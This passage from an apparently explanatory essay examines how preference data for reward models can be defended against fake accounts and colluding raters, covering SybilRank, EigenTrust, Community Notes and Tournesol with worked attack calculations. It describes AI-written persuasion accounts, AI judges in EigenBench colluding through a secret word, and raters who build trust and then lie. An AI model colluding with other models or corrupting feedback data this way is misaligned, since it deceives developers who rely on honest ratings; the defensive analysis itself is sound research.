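The researchers tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then the leading social network in Spain, with 11 million users. Tuenti's staff had been relying on reports from users, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Of the 200,000 accounts SybilRank ranked most suspicious, about 90% were fake, judging by random samples. The researchers estimated that staff could find those 180,000 fakes in 570 hours with SybilRank, compared with 10,300 hours using reports.

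Further down the list, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Some fakes had made friends with many real users, and SybilRank couldn't distinguish them from real accounts. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so the published figures show how accurate the list was but not what share of all fakes it caught.

For a reward model, the worrying fake accounts are the ones that evade detection. Tuenti mostly wanted to remove low-effort spam accounts, but somebody trying to change a model's output on one subject needs only a few accounts and can spend time making each one convincing.

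### Fakes with real friends

Studies of real social networks have largely undermined the assumption of a narrow passage. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues reviewed them in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* and concluded that honest users form many close communities with weaker links between them, rather than one well-connected region. An honest community far from the seeds can therefore look much like a cluster of fakes. SybilRank deals with this by placing seeds in every large community, but somebody has to find the communities and check the seeds first.

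Fakes don't always cluster, either. On the Chinese network Renren, most of the fakes that one study detected had no links to other fakes. Alvisi and colleagues found that sophisticated defences failed against crude attacks like these, although simple additional checks helped. They recommended the more modest goal of starting from a trusted person and identifying a limited number of other people who are probably honest, instead of classifying everyone. That might suit a developer well, since a company that needs 1,000 reliable raters doesn't have to decide whether the other ten million accounts are real.

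Later defences combined the network with other signs that an account is fake, such as how often people turn down its friend requests. In *Thank You For Being A Friend*, Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues tested three of these defences in simulations. The defences did better than the older methods, but once fake accounts had befriended enough real users, each either missed many fakes or accused many honest people.

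AI has made it easier to run convincing fake accounts. In April 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum for debate, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI-written accounts there for months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some invented personal histories, such as being a trauma counsellor. Users awarded them more than 100 "deltas", the forum's mark for a comment that changed someone's mind. Many people were angry when they found out, but they hadn't noticed anything wrong at the time.

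In a system like EigenKarma, the upvotes on those comments would have been arrows from real people to fake accounts. Because the upvotes were genuine, no analysis of the network could have identified them as false. The experiment lasted only months and took place among strangers on a forum that rewards good arguments, so it doesn't show that AI accounts could win trust everywhere. It would be harder, for example, to fool colleagues who had met in person.

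Audits wouldn't necessarily keep AI accounts out either. A capable model can judge most pairs of answers well, so an auditor who checked its work would be right to approve it. Once the account had earned trust through accurate judgments, its owner could use it to submit dishonest ratings on the one subject they cared about.

### One account per person

The remaining option is to check that each account belongs to a different person, which is called proof of personhood. If it worked, k would be zero, and a developer could restart the walk from all verified people equally without worrying that somebody had opened 97 accounts.

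Websites' traditional checks don't achieve this. According to Alvisi and colleagues, beating a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to tell people from programs, costs a fraction of a cent. Koll and colleagues cite black-market prices of $0.02 to $0.10 for a ready-made fake account. At those prices, the 97 accounts that gave Cal's side 99% of the weight would have cost less than $10.

Stronger checks tie an account to something that people can't easily duplicate. A developer that employs its raters can ask for identity documents and a bank account, which many payroll systems need anyway. Asking volunteers for these is more intrusive, and it shuts out people without papers. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Most of them live in poorer countries that few AI companies hear from, and a system that excluded them would lose their views.

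World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person a credential that they can use without revealing their name. People don't need documents, but they have to reach a scanning device and be willing to use it. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred the project from paying people for scans. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans, partly because offering cryptocurrency in return had undermined their consent.

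Paying people a small reward for a scan creates a second difficulty, because anyone poor enough to be tempted by the reward may also be tempted to sell the credential. An attacker can then buy verified accounts, and the check only raises the price of each one from a few cents to whatever people will accept. That helps against an attack that needs thousands of accounts, but much less against one that needs five. A credential also doesn't guarantee that its owner is the one judging the answers, since the owner can pass every comparison to an AI model.

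Proof of personhood also doesn't stop hoarding. Suppose the developer verifies Ann, Ben, Cal and a fourth rater, Dee, and restarts the walk from each of them with equal probability. Cal and Dee agree to trust only each other, while Ann and Ben assign trust as before. Cal and Dee then hold 0.765 of the weight, even though none of the accounts are fake.

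## Collusion among real participants

An identity check can establish that Cal and Dee are different people, but not that they vouch for each other honestly. An attacker needs persuasion or money to recruit a real person, and that person might tell somebody. But a real person can be more useful to the attacker than a new fake account, which has no trust, because a rater with years of good work may have a lot of trust to misuse.

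### Four attacks on EigenTrust

Kamvar and colleagues simulated attacks on a small file-sharing network, usually with 60 ordinary honest participants and three honest seeds. They gave the attackers an advantage by linking them to the best-connected participants and letting them answer a large share of requests. Downloaders favoured people with high trust scores, but 10% of the time they picked somebody with a score of zero to give newcomers a chance. Anyone who received a bad file tried again. Honest participants sent bad files by mistake 5% of the time.

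The simplest attackers worked alone, always sent bad files, and trusted anyone who sent bad files to them. The researchers raised the attackers' share of the network from 0% to 70% in steps of ten points. With EigenTrust, about 10% of downloads were bad, mostly because of honest participants' mistakes.

The attackers then formed a closed chain, each giving all their trust to the next. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The chain gained them almost nothing because no honest participant trusted anyone in it, so no trust reached it from the seeds. In a network without seeds, the same chain raised the attackers' scores greatly.

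The researchers then varied how often the collective sent good files, with 20 attackers and 53 honest participants, including the seeds. Some honest participants had good experiences with the attackers and passed trust to them. The damage peaked when half of the attackers' files were good, at which point 28% of downloads were bad. Attackers who sent more bad files than good ones would lose honest participants' trust in the long run, because EigenTrust subtracts bad experiences from good ones.

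In the last attack, the attackers split into two groups. Spies sent only good files to earn honest participants' trust, then gave all their own trust to accomplices who sent only bad files. The researchers tried ten mixes of spies and accomplices, always with 40 attackers and 63 honest participants. By supplying about 500 good files, the attackers caused about 5,000 bad downloads. The collective that behaved well part of the time caused about 2,500 for the same number of good files, but it had half as many members, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of spying. In every mix, EigenTrust did better than choosing sources at random.

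Kamvar and colleagues describe EigenTrust as highly effective even when 70% of participants form a malicious collective. Their simulations support this under four conditions:

- The attackers never behave well. The researchers tried shares as high as 70% only with lone attackers and the simple collective.
- None of the seeds belongs to the collective.
- The scores are correct. When participants settle the scores by majority vote, a collective with more than 40% of the network could influence them directly. This wouldn't affect a developer who calculates the scores centrally.
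- People can recognise a bad file when they get one. Dishonest judgments are harder to recognise, because they can look like ordinary disagreements.

### Why spies work

Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007), in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, repeated these attacks with 100 honest participants, five seeds and various numbers of attackers. The table shows the percentage of downloads that were bad when people chose sources with EigenTrust. The last column shows the results with a remedy the researchers designed.

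| Attackers' share | Working alone | Collective | Collective, sometimes honest | Spies and accomplices | Spies and accomplices, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| 25% | 7 | 7 | 11 | 39 | 3 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 10 | 22 | 56 | 2 |
| 70% | 14 | 15.5 | 25 | 60 | 2 |

With spies, attackers who made up 10% of the network did more damage than a simple collective that made up 70% of it.

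A small example shows how this could happen among raters. Ann is the only seed and the restart probability is 0.2, as before. Cal judges answers honestly, so Ann continues to trust Ben and Cal equally. But Cal trusts only Dee, who lies in every comparison and trusts only Cal. Ann and Ben have both audited Dee and found every judgment wrong, but EigenTrust sets negative trust to zero, so their audits have no effect on Dee's score. Dee gets 0.261 of the weight, more than twice Ben's 0.118.

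The remedy uses those bad experiences. Donato and colleagues first calculate everyone's "badness", which is the distrust that others direct at them, weighted by the others' trust scores:

badness_j = Σ_i t_i d_ij

Here d_ij is the share of i's distrust that goes to j. Ann and Ben distrust only Dee, so Dee's badness is 0.294 + 0.118 = 0.412. Cal's badness is zero, since Cal's own work is good. The second step gives each person a "dishonesty" score by adding up the badness of everyone they have assessed. Cal has vouched only for Dee, so Cal's dishonesty is 0.412, and the developer can exclude both of them. The developer would need to count only positive assessments in this step, because otherwise Ann would look dishonest for reporting Dee.

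The simulated colluders didn't try to use this remedy against honest people. If Cal and Dee both report that Ben's work is bad, Ben's badness is the sum of their trust scores, 0.588, which is higher than Dee's. Ann then looks dishonest too, because she vouched for Ben. Donato and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a defence against colluders who discredit honest participants. EigenTrust ignores distrust, which at least prevents this kind of slander.

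### A secret word

People can collude even when nobody knows whose work they are judging. Chang and colleagues tested this in EigenBench, where AI models judge one another's unsigned answers. The researchers started with three ordinary personas, each created by giving GPT-4.1 Mini different instructions. They then added up to five colluders, which they told to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it.

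The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The three ordinary personas' scores barely changed relative to one another, even when the colluders outnumbered them. However, the published chart rescales those three scores to keep their average fixed, so it doesn't show how much weight the three lost as a group. The colluders didn't always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect more obedient ones to dominate the ranking once they are in the majority.

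Colluders might not need a majority. Suppose that two of five models judging one another collude and keep 90% of their trust for themselves, while the three ordinary judges divide theirs equally among all five. In each round, 40% of the ordinary judges' weight flows to the colluders and only 10% of the colluders' weight flows back. The scores settle when the two flows are equal, which happens when the colluders have 80% of the weight. Restarting the walk among the ordinary judges with a probability of 0.2 would reduce this to 53%.

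Hiding names in audits has the same weakness. If auditors read one another's written explanations, colluding raters could agree on an unusual phrase and approve any explanation that contains it. The developer could show auditors only which answer a rater chose. That would leave little room for a signal, but the audit would then measure only agreement.

### Votes for sale

People can collude with strangers by paying them. Steemit, a social network that started in 2016, paid authors in cryptocurrency according to the votes on their posts. A vote counted for more if the voter held more shares in the system, and people could lend their shares to others.

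*Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) searched Steemit's public records from March 2016 to August 2018 for payments that an author sent with only a link to a recent post as the message, and whose recipient then voted for that post within a week of its publication. It found 2,939,051 such payments, or 16.17% of all transfers on the network. The busiest vote seller made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million.

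The sellers were apparently automated accounts, but real investors supplied much of their voting power. Large shareholders lent the accounts shares for rent, and the largest lender earned more than $1.5 million. Trust scores would be harder to rent out than shares, because most trust networks don't let people transfer their scores. A trusted rater could still sell individual judgments, and if one rater had the weight of ten, a buyer would have to bribe only one person instead of ten.

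The researchers could find these deals because buyers paid through Steemit's public ledger. They warned that sellers could avoid detection by taking payment in another currency, which anyone bribing a paid rater would presumably use. Steemit users could also profit from manipulation without paying each other. In simulations, *A Puff of Steem* (2018) found that people profited from voting for their own posts, and concluded that this may make the ranking of posts worse.

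### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Most colluders have something in common, such as an employer or a political cause, so a developer could discount agreement among people who nearly always agree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, does this on a large scale. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

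The system doesn't ask anyone to vouch for anyone else, or to state their politics. It fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm learns from the ratings. The scale usually corresponds to political orientation. When the rater and the note are on the same side, the product f_u f_n is positive, so the formula predicts a higher rating without a higher i_n. A note appears only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

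For example, suppose that μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater. A note gets 900 ratings of 1 from people at −0.5 on the scale, and 100 ratings that average 0.2 from people at +0.5. Its plain average is an impressive 0.92. If the raters' own numbers stay fixed, the best fit satisfies

0.3 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n = 1.0

0.3 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n = 0.2

which gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.8, so the note doesn't appear. Another 9,000 enthusiastic ratings from people at −0.5 would change nothing. If both groups had given the note an average of 0.9, i_n would be 0.6 and f_n would be 0, so it would pass.

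The real algorithm also penalises large values, which pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out the effect for a note with k ratings:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here r is the average rating after subtracting what the formula attributes to the baseline and to the raters' generosity and viewpoints. A note with r = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with r = 0.45 needs 72.

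Community Notes also keeps a reputation for each rater. New raters must rate at least ten notes before their ratings may count, according to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*. The algorithm runs twice, as described in *Community Notes by X*. After the first run, it checks how well each rater's ratings matched the outcomes, and the second run leaves out raters whose ratings matched poorly. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-off as two-thirds.

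### Manipulating Community Notes

Like other methods that judge raters by whether they agree with the result, this filter can fail when dishonest raters change the result. Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with dishonest raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When few raters were dishonest, the filter removed most of them. When about 12% were dishonest, they shifted the results so far that the filter no longer detected them, and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes.

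Dishonest raters who targeted only notes from one side had to make up about 20% of the population to suppress all of those notes. Notes from the other side appeared as before. If the honest raters were polarised or rated mainly notes from one side, a dishonest share of 5% could be enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

X's data covered about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 people. Manipulating a single note takes far fewer. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford and X's Community Notes team, examined accounts that build up rating histories typical of opposing viewpoints and then all support the same note. The core formula counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

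The researchers used real ratings but did not manipulate the live site. They found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings per note could lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold, assuming the accounts could reach any position on the viewpoint scale. With the narrower range that their simulated accounts reached, the figure was 7.0%. Lifting one note would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone plans, because X requires contributors to verify a phone number. Ten real people with their own phones could do the same for less.

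The estimate covers only the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. These checks are better at catching a group that manipulates many notes than one that acts once. Accounts that have built up opposing histories can easily meet the four-rating requirement. A published note attracts more attention, so honest raters may then vote it down.

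Selvam and colleagues therefore added a safeguard, which X now uses. X asks a random sample of contributors to rate each note and calculates a second score from their ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to around $3,000.

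Real people have openly organised to vote notes down. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes how the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the owner's X posts as unhelpful. The note had been visible on X but lost its helpful status about 24 hours later. The investigators found at least twenty similar requests by this channel and another. The timing suggests the request worked, though notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in.

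### Notes that never appear

Caution about manipulation also keeps good notes from appearing. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. The share published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes about 6%. According to Laprevotte, Meta concluded that its system was too slow and too easy to manipulate for the pilot to be expanded to more countries.

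Many unpublished notes probably have enough support but too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the core requirements except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have reached it if they had kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 69% received no ratings that counted after their first three days.

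The shortage of ratings also explains much of the error in the simulations. When each of 2,000 honest raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it left 30% to 40% unpublished even under favourable conditions, and over 80% when some honest raters were much more generous than others.

X began to address this in late 2025 by adding a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes going further and publishing any note whose support is at least as strong, on several measures, as that of a set number of notes X has already published. On 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Randomly chosen raters liked these about as much as the notes that only X's system published. But requiring many ratings also makes coordinated support harder, so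 relaxing that requirement could help colluders. Laprevotte's rule protects against one extra hostile rating but not against a group that supports a bad note.

A developer could apply the same formula to preference data by treating "answer A is better" as the note. The main obstacle would be the number of ratings, because even a popular claim needs about 18 ratings and many preference datasets have only one per pair. The method therefore seems practical only for a small set of contested or high-impact comparisons. Raters who differ mainly in skill also may not form two opposing groups.

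Random sampling is much easier to copy, because a developer with a paid workforce already decides who sees which comparison. If 20 of 1,000 raters collude and the developer randomly assigns five raters to each comparison, the colluders have a majority on about one comparison in 15,000. If raters could choose their comparisons, all 20 could judge the same one. Random assignment helps less when each comparison has only one rater, because the colluders then supply 2% of all labels. That is several times the 0.3% that attackers flipped in one successful experiment, although the colluders here couldn't choose which comparisons they received.

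## Limiting the influence of any one person

A platform that can't reliably spot fake accounts or colluders can still limit how much any one person changes the result. Tournesol, a website that publishes scores for YouTube videos, does this at several stages. Volunteers compare two videos at a time, using a scale from −10 to 10 to say which should be recommended more widely, and the site turns their judgments into a score for each video. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) explains the method and proves some of its limits.

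By August 2023 more than 7,000 contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons of more than 27,000 videos, and they were adding over 2,000 a week. That is tiny for social media but about the size of many preference datasets. One four-core server did all the calculations in 40 minutes per update, so a developer could easily afford the computing.

### A cap on trust

Anyone can open a Tournesol account. The seeds are people with email addresses from organisations that Tournesol's managers rely on to give each person only one address. Contributors can also vouch for one another, but a vouch means only that the other person is human and uses a single active account. Tournesol therefore uses trust scores to defend against fake accounts, without assuming that trusted people are better judges.

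The trust algorithm, LipschiTrust, adapts EigenTrust:

trust_j = min(start_j + 0.8 × Σ_i V_ij × trust_i, 1)

V_ij = 1 / (v_i + 5) if i vouches for j, and 0 otherwise

Here start_j is 0.8 for seeds and 0 for everyone else, and v_i is the number of people i vouches for. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so adding a seed adds trust instead of taking it from others.

The 5 represents a "sink" that everyone automatically vouches for as if it were five people. Trust sent to the sink disappears. Someone who vouches for one person offers that person a sixth of their trust, before the factor of 0.8 is applied. If they vouch for a second person, each gets a seventh. Under EigenTrust, the second vouch would halve what the first person received, which could make people reluctant to vouch for newcomers.

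The decay factor of 0.8 weakens trust at each step, much as a restart probability of 0.2 does. The cap of 1 matters for very popular people. If 100 seeds each vouched only for Cal, Cal would have 10.7 units of trust without the cap.

Hoang and colleagues prove a limit on what one person's vouches can do. Remove all of Cal's vouches, recalculate, and add up the changes in everyone's trust. With a decay of β, the total change is at most

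β / (1 − β) × Cal's trust without those vouches

With β = 0.8, Cal's vouches pass on at most 0.8 of Cal's trust, the recipients pass on at most 0.8 of that, and so on. The multiplier is therefore 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4, and the cap can only make these amounts smaller. Since nobody can have more than 1 unit of trust, nobody's vouches can shift more than 4 units in total. Adding fake accounts doesn't raise this limit, because fakes that depend on Cal's vouches have no trust of their own to pass on.

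Vouching also can't lower anyone's trust, so, as with EigenTrust, contributors can neither slander honest people nor report liars.

### Cal's attack again

With Ann as the only seed, the trust scores in the honest network are 0.814 for Ann, 0.105 for Ben and 0.093 for Cal. Cal then stops vouching for Ben and vouches for fake accounts instead, as in the attack that gave Cal's side 59% of the trust under EigenTrust.

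| Cal's fake accounts | Trust of Cal's side | Share of all trust |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 0.093 | 9% |
| One, vouching for Cal | 0.107 | 11% |
| Unlimited, each vouching only for Cal | 0.187 | 17% |
| 97, with all 98 accounts vouching for one another | 0.388 | 30% |
| Unlimited, all vouching for one another | 0.464 | 34% |

Fake accounts that vouch only for Cal gain Cal little trust, because five-sixths of their trust goes to the sink. Cal gains more by having every account vouch for all the others. With enough accounts, almost no trust reaches the sink, and Cal's gain can come arbitrarily close to the theorem's limit of four times the 0.093 that Cal gets from Ann.

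The 34% is therefore comparable to EigenTrust's 59%, and is lower only because Cal starts with less trust. The attack multiplies Cal's trust by about five, compared with about three under EigenTrust. With a single seed, the sink also comes close to letting Ann decide everything. In the honest network, it takes most of the trust that she could pass on, which leaves her with 80% of the total and reduces the effective number of raters to 1.5, from 2.68 under EigenTrust.

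The method makes more sense with many seeds. If 99 other seeds had 0.8 units each and none of them vouched for Cal, Cal's best attack would still yield only 0.46 units, or about 0.6% of the total.

### Votes for people nobody trusts

Most people don't have an email address that makes them a seed, and many don't know anyone who could vouch for them. Tournesol therefore gives even completely untrusted contributors some voting weight, but limits their combined weight.

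For each video, the site adds up the trust of everyone who has judged it, counting half the trust of people who judged it privately, to get a total T. It then sets a minimum voting weight and raises everyone below the minimum to it. The minimum is the highest value, up to 1, that adds no more than 2 + 0.1T units of weight in total.

Suppose five raters with trust 0.8 judge a video, along with 1,000 fake accounts that have no trust. T is 4, so the fakes may share 2.4 units of weight, or 0.0024 each. Together they hold 37.5% of the total 6.4 units. The attacker could have gotten the same share with only three fakes, each with a weight of 0.8, the same as a trusted rater.

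The fakes' share depends mostly on how many trusted people have judged the same video:

| Trusted raters (0.8 each) | Their total | The most fakes can hold | Fakes' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.16 | 57% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 37.5% |
| 20 | 16 | 3.6 | 18% |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 11% |

This would be a serious problem for preference data, because a fake account could be the only rater of a pair and would then get a full vote. A developer who copied the rule would probably want to drop the fixed allowance of 2 units, or wait until a few trusted people had judged the pair.

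Honest newcomers also share the allowance with the fakes. If 100 honest but untrusted people judged the video alongside 900 fakes, the honest people would have 0.24 units between them. The rule prevents fakes from outweighing trusted voters when many of them take part, but fakes can still outweigh the honest newcomers it was meant to include.

### A median that resists extreme scores

A group with 37.5% of the weight could do unlimited damage to an ordinary average by submitting extreme scores. To prevent this, Tournesol first uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model to turn each contributor's comparisons into personal scores. It then adjusts these for differences in how people use the scale, and combines them with a robust median. Leaving aside an adjustment for uncertain scores, the combined score m is the number that minimises

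m² / (2L) + Σ_n w_n |x_n − m|

where x_n is contributor n's score for the video, w_n is their voting weight, and L is 0.1. Each contributor pulls m towards their own score with a force of w_n, however far away that score is. The first term pulls m towards zero, so a video needs a fair amount of support to score highly. Adding one person with a full vote moves the result by at most 0.1.

Suppose the five trusted raters all give the video a score of 1, and the fakes give it −30. The weighted average would be −10.6. The robust median is 0.1 × (4 − 2.4) = 0.16, down from 0.4 without the fakes. On the site's public scale from −100 to 100, the video's score drops from 37 to 16.

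That is a much smaller drop, but it matters because Tournesol only recommends videos that score at least 20, so the fakes have kept it from recommending a video that every trusted rater liked. If 100 trusted raters had given the video a 1, the combined score would have stayed at 1 despite the fakes.

Promoting a bad video is harder. Fakes alone can have only 2 units of weight, which gives a public score of at most 19.6, just below the threshold. Hoang and colleagues point out that a recommendation therefore takes at least three contributors, but one person could control all three accounts. If Cal has 0.093 units of trust and adds two untrusted fakes, the three accounts have 2.1 units of voting weight, enough for a score of 20.6. A single seed who gave the video a low score would lower the public score to about 14, so the attack would work best on videos that nobody else had watched.

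The weakest step may be the adjustment of scales. Tournesol uses up to 100 of its most active contributors as a reference for everybody else, and requires each to have a trust score of at least 0.1. A single vouch from a seed who vouches for nobody else is enough, because it gives a score of 0.107. Hoang and colleagues write that they favoured accuracy over security at this step, and that they have no end-to-end security guarantee for the system.

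### Changes since 2023

The September 2024 revision of *Tournesol* (2022), which presents the method under the name Solidago, changes two important settings. Its main formula starts seeds at 1 instead of 0.8, although its appendix still lists 0.8. This change makes little difference to Cal's attack, which still captures at most 34% of all trust.

The revision's other change, which matters more, replaces the median with a 20% quantile, so roughly four-fifths of the voting weight has to favour a higher score than the one the video gets. This makes it harder to promote a video that many people dislike but easier to bury a good one, since opponents now need only about a fifth of the weight instead of half. With an allowance of 2 + 0.1T, fakes can hold more than a fifth until 17 trusted raters have judged the video. This may be a sensible trade for a recommendation site, which can always recommend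 something else. But a reward model has to compare whatever answers it gets, and lowering one answer's score favours its rival.

Hoang and colleagues mention language models only briefly, as a direction for future work, and report no experiment. They suggest that Tournesol's data identify content worth repeating, and that developers could use them to train models that fit human preferences better. A video that deserves a wide audience isn't necessarily a good example for a chatbot to follow, so the method of combining judgments seems more useful to a developer than the data.

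Borrowing the method would take some work because a median needs several people's scores for the same item, and most raters never see most answers. The developer would have to estimate each rater's preferences separately, predict how they would score every answer, and combine the predictions.

### Can a method make honesty the best policy?

Tournesol limits what dishonest contributors can gain, but some may still benefit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learned voting rules, warns that raters have reason to act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

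Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, with feature names added here, one of two raters cares only about accuracy and the other only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. A method that maximises the raters' total satisfaction chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each rater.

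Now the first rater pretends to hate brevity as much as the second rater likes it. Their stated preferences about brevity cancel out, so only accuracy counts and the method chooses B. The first rater's satisfaction rises to 0.75 and the second's falls to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one rater who misreports their preferences can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

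Taking the median of the raters' weights would help. If a third rater, like the second, cares only about brevity, the weights on brevity are 0, 1 and 1, and their median is 1. If the first rater claims −1 instead of 0, the median is still 1, so the lie has no effect. But the weights on accuracy are 1, 0 and 0, and their median is 0, so the first rater's honest concern for accuracy has no effect either.

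Every fully strategyproof method has a drawback like this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total satisfaction, which is 1% for 100 raters. The proof uses a classic result from voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can produce a poor result, because the one voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and nobody may like either of the two options. Real raters usually agree about a lot, so a developer shouldn't expect to lose 99% of the benefit, but the theorem rules out a strategyproof method that is close to optimal for every possible group.

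Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's preferences along with a margin of error, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimates within those margins. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. If all raters are honest, the shortfall from the best possible result is at most about

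√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

ignoring constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant with ten times as many raters, each of them would have to make 100 times as many comparisons. This is an upper bound, so the method may need far less data in practice.

The guarantee also assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. That is often untrue of language models, since a more thorough answer is usually longer.

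### Drawing one rater at random

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a simpler strategyproof method, the random dictatorship. For each prompt, the system draws a rater at random, with probabilities the developer has fixed in advance, and gives the answer that rater would want. A rater can't gain by lying, because their report only matters when they are drawn. A single model that varies its answers can produce the same results on average, at least approximately, so the developer doesn't need to hold a lottery for each prompt.

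Ordinary RLHF does much the same thing if raters always choose the answer they prefer, each rater accounts for the same share of judgments on every pair, and users later send the same mix of prompts. These conditions are strict, and they don't hold if a rater can pick which pairs to judge. Comparisons are harder to exaggerate than reported strengths of preference, because a rater can only choose one answer or the other.

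Random dictatorship ignores the strength of preferences, so it can favor a much worse option. Suppose nine raters prefer A by 1 point each, and the tenth prefers B by 100 points. B is far better in total, but random dictatorship picks A nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large. They also tested the method on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. It lost only a limited fraction of the possible benefit, because the data didn't contain such lopsided conflicts. Some people in the chatbot data still did worse than if the model had been chosen at random.

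A developer can set unequal probabilities, and could take them from a trust network. But the guarantee holds only if a rater's probability doesn't depend on their own answers. Trust scores from vouches could meet this condition if people vouched without looking at one another's ratings. Scores from audits could not, because a rater who wanted more weight would have a reason to give answers that auditors like. The guarantee also covers only lies about answers, so Cal could still gain from the dishonest vouches used in the attack.

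### When a few raters know more

Caps and medians reduce accuracy most when one person knows much more than the others. Suppose one of five raters picks the better answer 95% of the time, the other four do so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a cap gives everyone equal weight, the majority vote is right 80% of the time, 15 percentage points less than the expert alone. But if the developer follows one of the other four by mistake, accuracy drops to 60%. Following one person therefore beats the equal vote only if the developer is at least 58% sure of having found the expert.

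Hao and Duan (2026) show in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that if one rater is always right, a median never gives that rater all the weight, so its total loss compared with following them grows in proportion to the number of rounds of feedback. They also prove that methods in the Dawid and Skene family can reward dishonesty, because raters can look reliable by siding with the expected majority.

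Their alternative is to update weights after checking the correct answers. Raters report a probability that the first answer is right, and after each round the system multiplies their weight by

1 − α × (average squared error)

where α is a small constant. Squaring the error makes honesty pay. If a rater believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while exaggerating to 0.8 gives 0.28. Under cruder rules, exaggeration can pay. Hao and Duan give an example in which it doubles the rater's expected weight.

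With 50 raters and 1,000 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.06. If one rater is always right and the other 49 always report 0.5, the accurate rater's share of the weight rises from 2% to 64% over 300 rounds. Hao and Duan prove that the system's average loss per round approaches the best rater's as the number of rounds grows.

This works when the correct answer eventually becomes known, as in their example of traffic reports that road sensors later confirm. Many judgments about chatbot answers are never checked this way. For unvetted users, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. It takes dozens of comparisons to tell an accurate user from one who guesses. If the stronger model gives the better answer 80% of the time, a user who judges with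 90% accuracy will choose its answer 74% of the time, and one who guesses will choose it 50% of the time.

Hao and Duan also assume that raters want as much weight as possible over the long run. A rater who was accurate for 300 rounds just to lie in the next one would have 64% of the weight by then, compared with one vote among 50 under a cap.

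## How early reputation turns into lasting influence

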